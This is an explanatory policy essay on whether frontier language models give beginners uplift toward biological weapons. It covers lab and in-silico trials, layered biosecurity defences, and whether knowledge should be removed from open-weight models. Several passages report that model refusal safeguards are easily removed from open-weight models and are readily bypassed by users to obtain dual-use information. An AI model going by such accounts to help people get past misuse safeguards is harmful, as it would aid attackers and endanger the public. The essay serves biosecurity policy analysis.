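| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant (P = 0.759 for the core sequence and 0.059 for growing cells). But the group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. After the trial, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

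The main result is less informative than the number of participants suggests. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that a person must succeed at all three core tasks, so the chances multiply. With a 40% chance at each, for example, only 0.4³ ≈ 6% would complete the sequence, and one or two lucky participants could change which group did better. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

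### Was information the bottleneck?

On one reading, the beginners failed because they lacked skills that can't be learned from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches things that written instructions can't. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The group with models also lost confidence in the models' usefulness over the weeks.

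On this reading, removing facts from the models in the trial could have done little to protect against beginners. Those models had all their knowledge and no classifiers, and they still added little to what people could do with a search engine.

The other reading is that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' conversations and notebooks to examine a task that few people completed. Participants first had to work out on paper which of the supplied materials to combine and how. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people with models who got that far had requested the right materials, but only 12 finished the task. That made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

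But the notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a choice that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% on the original count. Bad advice from the models explains part of this failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and therefore expect that future trials could find a greater benefit.

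Participants already had the information needed to solve the puzzle, and the models went wrong in analysing it, so this doesn't show that information was the bottleneck or that blocking it would work. Deleting a list of rare facts from a 2026 model wouldn't bring those mistakes back. Blocking a whole subject might, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave nonsensical answers to medical questions, but legitimate researchers would get the same bad answers.

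Studies on computers show much larger effects than the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on difficult biology problems that they could solve at a desk, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, so the participants weren't getting the most out of them. The study is strong evidence that models help beginners with the parts of the work that involve information and analysis, but it didn't test whether those people could carry out the work in a laboratory.

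A laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models would be the best way to choose between the two readings, but nobody seems to have published one. Cost is a smaller obstacle than it may appear. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. The trial also took four people more than a year, and models improve a lot in that time.

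### Where blocking fits among other safeguards

In an interview with RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model "one small step" on the long path to a biological weapon, which also involves obtaining materials and making them work. Defenders have a chance to intervene at each stage.

RAND (2026) published a strategy based on this idea in August, with Guerra as lead author. Its nine measures fall into four groups:

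- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and vetted access to sensitive ones.
- One extends the screening of customers and of the products they order, so that suppliers don't sell the ingredients of a weapon to the wrong people.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments.
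- Three discourage attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker, and a rapid response to outbreaks.

Knowledge blocking belongs in the first group. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) includes techniques for removing information among its priorities for a layered defence. RAND expects limits on information and materials to work best against individuals with few resources. A well-funded group or a state can bypass them, so the strategy relies more on detection and raising the risk of getting caught.

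Combining safeguards can stop more attempts than any one of them alone, which is part of the case for using several. Four safeguards that each independently stopped half of all attempts would let only (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 through. In practice safeguards are not independent, because an organisation that can retrain a filtered model probably also has experts and its own equipment, and these resources are likely to get it past several of them. Adding blocking to other limits on access is therefore less effective against such an organisation than this calculation implies.

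Monitoring can catch some of what the other layers miss. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints RAND's main findings, gives the example of a person who tries several models and buys from several suppliers. Each company sees only ambiguous activity, and the pattern becomes clear only when they combine their records. No system for sharing these records exists on the scale RAND wants.

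### What developers already do

The leading companies rely mainly on controlling how people use their models. The Irish Times describes software that detects and blocks suspicious questions, general monitoring of accounts, and vetted access to advanced capabilities at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Amodei has suggested building on pharmaceutical companies' existing rules for handling dangerous material, which could make it easier to decide whom to trust. According to CBS News, Anthropic has also banned and reported accounts that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

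These safeguards are the main line of defence, but they performed poorly in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information from the models. The participants used models from 2025, and the companies have added protections since.

Screening DNA orders is the most important check outside the AI companies. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats it as one of two critical points for stopping an attack, along with safeguards on the models. Like a block list, traditional screening can miss a new design that doesn't resemble anything already known to be dangerous. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that AI-designed sequences can evade it. Blocking facts inside a model can't fill this gap, because the developer's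 list is missing the same designs.

### Should developers block knowledge before an open release?

Blocking is most useful when a company publishes a model's weights, because classifiers, account bans and vetted access work only when someone hosts the model. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of leading closed models. She said that removing the safeguards that make the open-weight models refuse was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

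Knowledge that never entered the weights is harder to restore, especially for someone who doesn't know what text to look for. RAND thinks limits on information can stop this kind of lone, poorly resourced actor. Since filtering had so little downside for O'Brien and colleagues, it seems worthwhile for a developer who is going to release the weights anyway, at least for a narrow subject that few users need.

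The main objection is that blocking could make a dangerous release look safe. A developer might remove a list of facts, report a low WMDP score and conclude that the model can't help anyone cause harm, even though it can still reason, diagnose faults and operate other programs. Nobody can check that conclusion directly because, as Guerra told The Irish Times, testing the whole process would mean letting someone build a weapon.

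Few developers do even the checks that are possible. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's standards for evaluating such models, and most met none.

Blocking knowledge in one company's model also achieves little if another company publishes an equally capable model that still has it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how, within weeks of one open-weight release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. A person looking for hazardous information would download the least restricted model, while users of the blocked model would still get worse answers about biology or security because of the safeguard.

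Some supporters of open models would rather keep dangerous knowledge in the models. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July arguing that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument in computer security, where a defender can start using a model within hours. But Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, replies that attackers change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Biology probably favours the attacker even more, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.
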